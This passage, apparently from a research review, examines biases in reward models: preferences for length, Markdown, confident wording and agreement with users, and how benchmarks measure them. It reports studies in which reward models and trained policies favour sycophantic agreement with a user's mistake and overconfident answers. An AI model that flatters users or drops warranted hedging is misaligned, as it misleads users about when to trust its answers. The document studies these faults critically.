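| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed, plain | Incorrect: detailed, Markdown |
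|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In easy pairs, the correct answer has the richer style; in normal pairs, the styles match; and in hard pairs, the incorrect answer has the richer style. Accuracy at each level is the average over three combinations of styles, and random guessing would score 50% at every level.

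One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. A reward model called URM gave 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly says the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by 0.01 to 4.47. Adding an empty closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66.

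### What the average hides

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The top one, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% at judging correctness, with 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard ones.

The normal score shows that the model can often tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The hard pairs use the same content, but their styles favour the incorrect answer, and accuracy falls by 28 points. Style therefore turned a right choice into a wrong one in at least 28 of every 100 comparisons. In easy pairs, style turned wrong choices into right ones, and the average combines these undeserved successes with the failures in hard pairs.

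Two reward models can have the same average but opposite preferences. Shinoda and colleagues ran FsfairX on RM-Bench before and after applying the length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The last row of the table comes from Liu, Yao and colleagues, who derived scores from the chatbot SOLAR.

| Source of the scores | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
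| FsfairX with length correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The correction left the average unchanged, but FsfairX went from favouring the richer style to favouring the plainer one, so comparing only the averages would hide the change.

The hard score is an average over very different subjects. The top model's 46.6% includes 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in coding, so in both it chose the wrong answer about 70% of the time when that answer had the richer style. Safety raises the overall figure. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a correction method, reports hard scores for five reward models that average 26.1% for chat, 32.4% for coding, 40.9% for maths and 84.7% for safety. The paper's overall figure of 52.5% gives every pair equal weight. Giving the four subjects equal weight yields 46.0%, which is below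 chance. Safety pairs are easier because one answer complies and the other refuses, and a reward model can detect that difference without checking any facts.

### Is a hard pair only a matter of style?

RM-Bench's short answers are summaries, so they lose content along with length. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones 406. A reader could reasonably get more from the detailed answer, even with one planted error, than from a single correct sentence. The benchmark counts preferring the detailed answer as a mistake, which is defensible if the standard is factual accuracy, but the low chat score partly reflects a preference for fuller answers. Comparing a detailed plain answer with a detailed Markdown one isolates the effect of formatting better, since GPT-4o had instructions not to change the content.

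The objection is weaker for maths, because the short correct solutions average 319 tokens, which is enough to show working, and good presentation can't make a wrong final result more helpful.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench scores predict the results of training, using four reward models trained on different preference datasets and the policies trained with each. Reward models with higher hard scores in chat produced policies whose ratings depended less on style. Across maths, coding and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and the policies' results was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They call this a strong correlation in the abstract, but with only four reward models, a correlation that high would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

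### Where newer reward models stand

The largest improvement came with the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which were trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had selected from a larger pool. Three of these models also appeared in the maths test of verbosity. The last row of the table below shows a 9-billion-parameter model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained on an older Skywork dataset of about 80,000 pairs.

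| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B on older data (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

Skywork-Llama-8B scores less than nine points lower on hard pairs than on normal ones, whereas the leading model of 2024 scored 28 points lower. An experimental version, trained on additional pairs with corrected labels, scores 93.5% on hard pairs. These results were still among the best in 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an RM-Bench average of 92.8% for Skywork-Llama-8B and 91.5% for its own best system, a judge built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 language model. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet still described the Skywork series as the state of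 the art in robustness to length and formatting.

Newer reward models don't reliably score higher, though. The Gemma model, trained in 2026 on older data, does slightly worse on hard pairs than the leading model of 2024. Better data evidently helps. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding selected pairs improved overall results, while adding 12 million unselected pairs did not. But data can't be the whole explanation. Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are about the same size and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet their scores on hard pairs differ by 16 points. The underlying language model must matter too, but the results don't show which of its properties is responsible.

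### JudgeBiasBench: the same pair before and after

A reward model can fail a hard pair in RM-Bench because it is biased towards Markdown or because it misjudges the maths. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to separate bias from error with a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. For each bias, they sampled 500 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers, removing the attribute being tested from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the rewritten pairs, and they kept those on which it agreed with the original human choice. For formatting, which they call "beauty", 304 pairs remained.

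Their measure, sensitivity, is the share of pairs the model judged correctly before the rewrite that it gets wrong afterwards. If a reward model starts with 80 correct choices and 16 of them flip, its sensitivity is 20%. The measure still includes some plain error, because a model that guesses gets some pairs right by luck and may then flip many of them. The LLM judge JudgeLM-7B chose correctly on only 53.4% of the original pairs, barely better than chance, and its sensitivity across all the biases was 31.6%.

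The seven reward models tested were about equally accurate on the original formatting pairs, at 78% to 82%, but their sensitivity to formatting varied far more, from 20.4% for Skywork-Llama-8B to 50.2% for GRM-Llama3-8B. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how easily formatting can sway a reward model. Formatting affected six of the seven models more than any of the benchmark's other six style attributes, which include length, confident wording and flattery. The best LLM judges were less sensitive to formatting, at 12.2% for Kimi-K2 and 13.7% for o4-mini.

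Rewriting can also flip a model's choice for reasons unrelated to the attribute, and the sensitivity figure includes those flips. Zhou and colleagues report flips in both directions, pooled over the seven style tests and two tests of gender and race. For GRM-Llama3-8B, 552 choices went from right to wrong and 220 from wrong to right, a clear shift towards the worse answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, 288 went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, and overall accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.5%, just short of statistical significance. Much of Skywork-Llama-8B's apparent sensitivity may therefore come from the rewriting itself.

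The filter may have the opposite effect. If the new formatting swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro, its choice differed from the human one and the filter dropped the pair. In the remaining pairs, a strong judge could still pick the better response, so they may be easier than typical conflicts between style and quality.

### Arena-StyleConflict: real answers and real votes

Both benchmarks depend on a language model to rewrite answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues avoided this in Arena-StyleConflict, which they published in September 2026 along with their correction method. They started with 140,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and kept single-turn English conversations without code in which the voter had a clear favourite. From these they selected pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer and the rejected one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. The test is a sample of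 1,000 such pairs.

The five reward models matched the voters' choices on only 32.8% of these pairs on average, compared with 52.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. Their ranking also changed. Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, from the 2025 series, had the best hard score of the five on RM-Bench, at 60.0%, but scored only 22.9% here. InternLM2-7B scored 58.3% on RM-Bench and 50.7% here. A developer choosing between these two by their hard scores would have picked the one that much more often gives a higher score to long answers that users rejected. This difference doesn't show up on RM-Bench, because it has no pairs of naturally written answers with a user's vote.

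The 32.8% still exaggerates the bias, because the researchers chose the pairs by how people voted. Suppose 60% of users would prefer the longer answer in each of 1,000 pairs because it covers more, and one user votes on each pair. About 400 votes go to the shorter answer, and only those 400 pairs enter the test. A reward model that always picked the majority's choice would score 0%, even though it matched 60% of all the votes and no model could do better without information about the individual voters. A score below 50% therefore doesn't prove bias here, though it would if every pair had an objectively correct answer.

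Estimating the bias would also require the reward models' accuracy on the matching pairs in which the voter chose the longer answer. RM-Bench's easy pairs provide such a comparison, as do JudgeBiasBench's unedited pairs. The comparison between InternLM2-7B and Skywork-Qwen-1.7B is more reliable than either score alone, because both models were tested on the same selected pairs, but the gap between their scores could still partly reflect how closely each matches majority taste.

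Arena-StyleConflict also can't separate formatting from length. The longer answer needs at least as much Markdown as the shorter one, so a pair with no Markdown in either answer qualifies. And a vote records which answer a user preferred, which may not be the correct one.

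## Do they favour a confident or flattering tone?

Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and this tendency is stronger in the leading models of 2025 than in a much weaker one from 2023. They can also favour answers that agree with a user's mistake, although most of the newer models favour such answers less than half the time. Both preferences are harder to judge than a preference for length or bold text, because "I'm not sure, but it's Lima" makes a weaker claim than "It's Lima", and the user may be right.

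### Confidence ratings

One way to test tone is to keep each answer the same and change only a confidence rating at the end. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answer pairs from RewardBench and added an instruction before each question to give a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They then ended each answer with a random rating, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. For instance, one answer about cleaning a car explains washing, waxing and vacuuming, then ends "Confidence: 2."

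When the reward models compared two copies of the same answer, they consistently favoured the copy with the high rating, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of the original pair. They chose the worse answer much more often when it had the high rating and the better answer had the low one. All the reward models in the study showed this bias to some degree, but it was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction about ratings.

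The preference for high confidence ratings is only partly a fault, because a high rating suits a good answer. It is harder to defend for the worse of two answers, although that answer isn't always wrong. The choice of numbers may also affect the results. A Stanford group found in *One Bias After Another* that some reward models favour particular numbers on such scales, so it used the words "low", "medium" and "high" in a similar test. For each correct answer, the group recorded which label earned the highest score and whether the reward model had ranked that answer first. The correlation between the two was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, between 0.07 and 0.27 for the other newer models, and zero for DeBERTa. To some extent, then, the newer models favour higher confidence when they rank the answer first.

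A policy can pick up the reward model's preference for confidence if it states its own confidence during training. Leng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 policy twice with the same reward model, once on ordinary prompts and once with some prompts that asked it to rate its confidence. The two policies were about equally accurate on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, at 76.4% and 77.5%. But the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 17 percentage points for the first and 22 for the second. Since 77.5 plus 22 is almost 100, the second policy apparently claimed near-total confidence on nearly every question. The second policy had the wider gap in nine of the twelve comparisons across datasets and prompt styles.

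### Doubt expressed in words

Ordinary answers express doubt with phrases such as "I think it's". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a DeBERTa reward model to score such phrases in answers to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedges averaged −1.86. This reward model scored hedges lowest, but it did not favour confident wording as such, since expressions of certainty also scored below plain statements.

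Zhou and colleagues then looked for the cause in four datasets used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the preferred answers and 2.95% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty and that this bias contributes to overconfidence in language models.

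The counts don't fully support that conclusion. They imply that about 47% of the hedged answers were preferred, only slightly below half. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so its labels may not reflect human taste. The counts also don't show whether the hedged answers were worse. When the researchers gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models in another part of the study, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with expressions of certainty 53%. If the hedged answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, annotators who cared only about accuracy would have rejected more of them.

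### "I'm not entirely sure"

The Stanford group removed this problem by putting the same answer into two sentences: "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that an unbiased reward model capable of the task should rank the versions as follows, with ties allowed:

1. the right answer, stated plainly
2. the right answer, hedged
3. a wrong answer, hedged
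4. a wrong answer, stated plainly

The test used the same five reward models as the maths test of verbosity, with questions from four collections: GSM8K for maths, MMLU for academic subjects, PlausibleQA for general knowledge and BigBench for mixed reasoning tasks. The middle columns of the table show how often each model scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it. Under the ideal ranking, this should happen at least half the time. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, on average, when the right answer had a hedge and the wrong one did not.

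| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |

All five models preferred plainly stated wrong answers overall. The only exception among the twenty results was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. On the maths questions, every model chose a plain wrong answer over a hedged right one more than half the time, and Skywork-Llama-8B did so 73.5% of the time. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was already near chance without hedges.

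Some of these preferences could come from errors about which answer is right. A reward model that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one has good reason to prefer it without the hedge. The group therefore separated out the questions on which a model had ranked a wrong answer above the right one. On those questions, the model should favour the hedged version of the right answer, because it had scored that answer lower. Skywork-Llama-8B instead favoured the plain version 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the collection, almost as often as on questions it had ranked correctly (93% to 100%). AllenAI-Llama-8B came much closer to the ideal on PlausibleQA, where it favoured the plain version 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 24% when it had not.

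The test covers only one phrase, "I'm not entirely sure", attached to very short answers. The phrase gives no information about what is uncertain or why. A reward model might score an informative expression of uncertainty quite differently, such as a sentence explaining that a safe dose depends on the patient's weight.

### When a hedge is evidence

In ordinary text, a hedge is a clue to whether the answer is right. In the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected, hedged ones were right 32% of the time and confident ones 53%. Suppose someone who can't check the facts must choose between a hedged answer and a confident one. At those rates, if the answers are independent and exactly one is right, it will be the confident one 71% of the time. A reward model that learned to prefer confident answers would therefore have learned something true about its training data. The Stanford group attached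 hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so hedges gave no clue to correctness in their test, but the reward model had no information showing this.

Treating confident wording as a sign of accuracy becomes a problem once a policy trains on the reward model's scores. The policy can earn higher scores by dropping its hedges without getting any more answers right, and confident wording then stops indicating accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that even a penalty meant to correct length bias made a policy overconfident.

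When hedges disappear, users lose a cue for when to check an AI's answer. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game in which they could rely on an AI's answer or look it up. Players relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, and looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers and expressions of certainty only on right ones, players made the correct choice 97% of the time. When the AI was sometimes confidently wrong in the first 20 rounds, players still did worse in later rounds, after its wording had become reliable.

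### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, began with the preference data. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression that predicts which answer the annotator preferred:

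P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ₁ is 1 if answer A has more of the first feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they don't differ. α₁ is the weight that best fits the annotators' choices. The other terms work the same way. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage, other things being equal. But the analysis relied on GPT-4's labels to control for other features. If those labels missed some true answers, the effect of agreement could partly reflect truth, because users are often right.

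Sharma and colleagues next collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They used the reward model that had trained Anthropic's Claude 2 to score three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

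The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for flattery on its own. The bare corrections were short and written by hand, while the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 samples, as chosen by a reward model. A general preference for full, polished answers could explain much of the result. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison because both replies give reasons, although only the agreeing ones had gone through that selection. However, the hardest misconceptions were those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. If the reward model had similar factual gaps, it may simply have failed to detect the error.

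The researchers also tested whether optimising against this reward model made answers more sycophantic. Best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured: changing an answer to fit the user's opinion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, repeating such mistakes became more common, as did giving warmer feedback on arguments the user liked. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the answers the same reward model scored highest were less sycophantic, so it could evidently distinguish answers that were more truthful than the ones it ordinarily favoured.

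### What later work has confirmed

The Stanford group confirmed that newer reward models can side with a user who is wrong. They added "I think the answer is X" to multiple-choice questions and kept only the questions the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion. A model that ignored bad advice would score 0% in the first column below and 100% in the second.

| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion | Sides with the user's right suggestion |
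|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The second column shows that some choices changed for reasons other than agreement with the user. Skywork-Llama-8B switched away from the right answer on 11% of questions even though the user had just suggested it, so changing the prompt seems to be enough to alter some choices. DeBERTa's choices matched the user's suggestion about equally often whether it was right or wrong, and its figures may mostly reflect instability. AllenAI-Llama-8B gives the clearest evidence of sycophancy, because it almost never switched away from a right answer that the user supported but did so for more than half of its right answers when the user suggested a wrong one. The effect also varies by subject. Skywork-Llama-8B followed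 51% of wrong suggestions in maths but only 12% in PlausibleQA.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim about human preferences. It examined three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. The data may therefore teach a reward model to agree in some situations without teaching it to flatter in general.

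A sycophantic chatbot is also weak evidence of a sycophantic reward model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three language models with published intermediate versions. After learning from example answers but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it, on each of three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, these models learned directly from preference pairs, so the study doesn't show how much a separate reward model might add. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning.

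A developer can't solve the problem by making a reward model ignore the user's opinion, because users often supply correct information. The Stanford group tested whether a simple classifier could tell helpful agreement from harmful agreement using the reward models' internal activations. They scored the classifier by how often it ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing would score about 0.5. It scored 0.49 to 0.77, depending on the reward model, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for telling hedged answers from plain ones. The reward models represent hedging quite distinctly, but they represent agreement with a mistaken user much like agreement with a user who is right.

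### Familiar styles and unfamiliar dialects

Developers often train reward models on text written by other language models, so the reward models might learn to favour the way those models write. To test this, the Stanford group took 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts and calculated how probable each answer was under ten language models. From each model's figure, they subtracted the median for the other nine. A high result means the answer is unusually typical of that model, not just ordinary English.

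For each reward model, the correlation between this measure and the score had an average size of about 0.1, which corresponds to 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores. Some correlations were larger, and all five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The reward models did not consistently favour the style of the language model they were built on. For example, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B is based on Qwen3-0.6B, but its correlation with that model's style was −0.05.

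The group says style contaminates the rewards, but the correlations don't establish a bias. They pool answers to many prompts, so they could arise because scores run higher on some prompts than others, without any preference for style. Answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B may also be of higher quality. Comparing answers of equal quality to the same prompt would test for bias more directly.

A reward model's choice can also depend on how the user writes. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar et al., 2025) found that small changes to the opening words of a prompt systematically shifted which answer reward models preferred, including along lines of race and gender. The shifts appeared across several preference datasets and model architectures. Some facts about a user should affect the choice, as when sex matters to a medical question, but they shouldn't change how a model ranks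 two answers to a request to fix a spreadsheet formula.

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire and colleagues tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Some of the African American Language texts were machine translations and others were written by people. The reward models matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on African American Language, and they often gave it lower scores. Awkward machine translation could account for some of the difference, but the human-written texts make this less of a concern. The reward models also favoured replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Giving lower scores to a dialect is more clearly a bias than giving lower scores to hedging, because dialect, unlike hedging, gives no indication of whether an answer is right.

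## Do they copy human taste or add errors of their own?

Reward models do both. When people and reward models judged the same pairs, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did, but they chose padded answers 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. Some other preferences come from the language model that a reward model is built on and are present before any training on preference pairs.

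How to fix a reward model's bias depends on where the bias came from. If the model copies its annotators' liking for long answers, a developer can change the annotators or their instructions. If training produced a preference that the annotators never had, more labels of the same kind may not help.

### Three standards of error

Researchers decide whether a reward model's style preference is an error by comparing it with human choices, an LLM judge's verdicts, or factual correctness. Suppose a user asks which planet has the most known moons. One answer confidently names Jupiter and lists its largest moons, while the other correctly says "I think it's Saturn." If most annotators pick Jupiter without looking it up, a reward model that also picks Jupiter agrees with human choices but makes a factual error. An LLM judge that knows the answer would probably also count that choice as an error.

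None of the three standards is reliable everywhere. Correctness can't settle a choice between two accurate answers, or between two drafts of an email. Human choices include mistakes. Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that LLM judges put style ahead of factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following. Wang and colleagues, who use Claude as their standard, expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable enough. They also checked their final list of biases by hand and kept only those that people would find undesirable.

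The training labels alone often can't show whether a reward model has copied its annotators' taste. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that many reward functions fit the same comparisons, however many there are. If the more informative answer is also the longer one in every pair, a network that learns to reward information and one that learns to reward length will fit the labels equally well. The two networks differ only on answers that are long without being informative, so a test needs human choices on pairs that include such answers.

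### What people reward

People share some of the faults found in reward models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group marked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the text being summarised lowered it much less.

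The raters may have cared about facts but failed to notice the errors. To test this, the researchers told language models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone, and they themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The crowdworkers also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

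The researchers concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased, and they knew what result they expected. The direction of the result is still hard to explain away, because they and the crowdworkers marked the same texts. A reward model that copied these crowdworkers perfectly would favour confident errors, so the preference for confidence described earlier needn't be a training fault. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but that may be partly because better answers sound more assured.

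In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) found that answers with factual errors received higher ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating each quality separately improved LLM judges' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers'. This fits the idea that people miss factual errors, rather than notice them and decide they matter less than grammar.

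Votes on Chatbot Arena show a preference for length on a much larger scale. The site ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry regression, in which each model has a strength and the difference in strengths predicts the vote. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style terms to this regression, for length, headers, bold text and lists. The length term is

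(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. Length turned out to be the dominant style factor, and formatting had much smaller effects. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

The regression gives every language model its own strength, so the length term isn't simply picking up that better models write more. It mostly reflects whether an answer does better when it is longer than usual for the two models being compared. But the longer answer may also be better on that occasion, for instance because it includes the working for a reasoning question. Li and colleagues give this example and call the analysis observational. Arena gave the same warning when it later extended the method to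 the sentiment of answers.

People have a modest preference for longer responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to propose principles that might explain people's choices, then measured what share of the choices each principle reproduces. Guessing would reproduce 50%. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" reproduced 57.1% in Chatbot Arena data, 57.7% in PRISM (a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics), and 52.2% in AlpacaEval.

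The researchers stress that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them. Still, the figures limit how much of a reward model's bias human taste can explain. In the Arena data, people rejected the longer answer about 43% of the time, so a reward model that nearly always prefers the longer answer isn't copying them. When one answer was more "general and vague", people picked it only about 26% of the time in both the Arena and PRISM data.

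### Taste differs between datasets

Human taste also depends on which people a developer asked, and about what. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven preference datasets without choosing attributes to look for in advance. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other for each pair of answers. They trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to break these differences down into 32 features, about four of which are active in any pair. They then used a language model to describe each feature in words, and a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

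People preferred structured formatting across datasets. Markdown raised the win rate by 19 percentage points in Arena data, and writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points in Community Alignment, a dataset about personal values and advice. Most other preferences varied between datasets, and some reversed. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points on Arena, often when the other answer was unsafe, whereas Anthropic's annotators penalised answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. A reward model trained on a mix of these datasets gives each answer a single score, and which preferences that score reflects may depend on little more than how many pairs each dataset contributes.

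Even a reward model that copies the labels faithfully can score answers wrongly on new prompts. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. Sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. As far as Movva and colleagues can tell, the annotators weren't hostile to the subject, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model that learned to mark sustainability down everywhere would agree with the annotators on these prompts, but it would wrongly penalise the subject in answers about insulating a house, where it is relevant.

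These estimates are correlations, and they exclude maths, coding and other questions with an objectively correct answer. The 32 features also only partly account for the choices. Their improvement over guessing is 67% of what a reward model trained on the same data achieves.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs of answers, and found that the experts favoured verbose answers less than the others did. On a scale where 0 means no relation between verbosity and the label and 1 means the more verbose answer always wins, the two sets of expert labels scored 0.30 and 0.32, both sets of non-expert labels 0.37, and GPT-4 Turbo 0.38. A reward model that scored between the experts and the non-experts would therefore look biased towards verbosity when compared with the experts'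 labels, but not when compared with the non-experts'.

### People and reward models on the same pairs

Dataset studies can't show what people would choose if only the style differed, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) had people and reward models judge the same counterfactual pairs. They tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

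Each test used 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the attribute, and then rewrote that version to tone the attribute down. Three people compared the two rewrites, and the majority decided. The judges were paid online workers, except in the vagueness test, where three of the researchers judged because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

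The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset of about 80,000 pairs. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so equally often. They chose the padded version on 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon on 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. They chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. On sycophancy, the reward models did no worse than people, who chose the more agreeable answer about half the time. Three LLM judges in the same study chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, so anyone using such a judge as the standard would have missed much of the sycophancy.

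The length result is probably compatible with the Arena votes, in which people favoured longer answers. Longer answers on Arena often contain more, whereas GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and "change nothing else". People apparently like the content that usually comes with length and dislike padding, while the reward models seem to have learned to favour length itself. This is the best evidence that training adds errors of its own, though the two groups of people also differ. Arena's voters are volunteers asking their own questions, while the paid workers had to justify each choice in writing and may have read more carefully.

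Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of individual pairs on average. This number is harder to interpret, because some disagreement would occur even between judges who chose each kind of answer equally often. If people and reward models each chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but independently, they would disagree on 19% of pairs. The actual figure was 12.6%. For sycophancy, independent choices would produce 50% disagreement, and the actual figure was 40.6%. The reward models matched people's overall rate there, but they often picked the agreeable answer in different cases. For jargon, disagreement exceeded 50%, slightly more than independent choices would produce, so there was no sign that the reward models' choices tracked when people would accept a technical term.

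The human judgments were also noisy. The reported agreement rates imply that the three annotators were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, although the option of declaring a tie makes unanimity rarer. A second panel would surely have reversed many of the first panel's verdicts on length, and without one we can't tell how much a perfect reward model would disagree with the first. The overall rates are more reliable. With about 90 pairs, chance could move the 33.7% by about ten points either way, not enough to reach the reward models' 60.1%.

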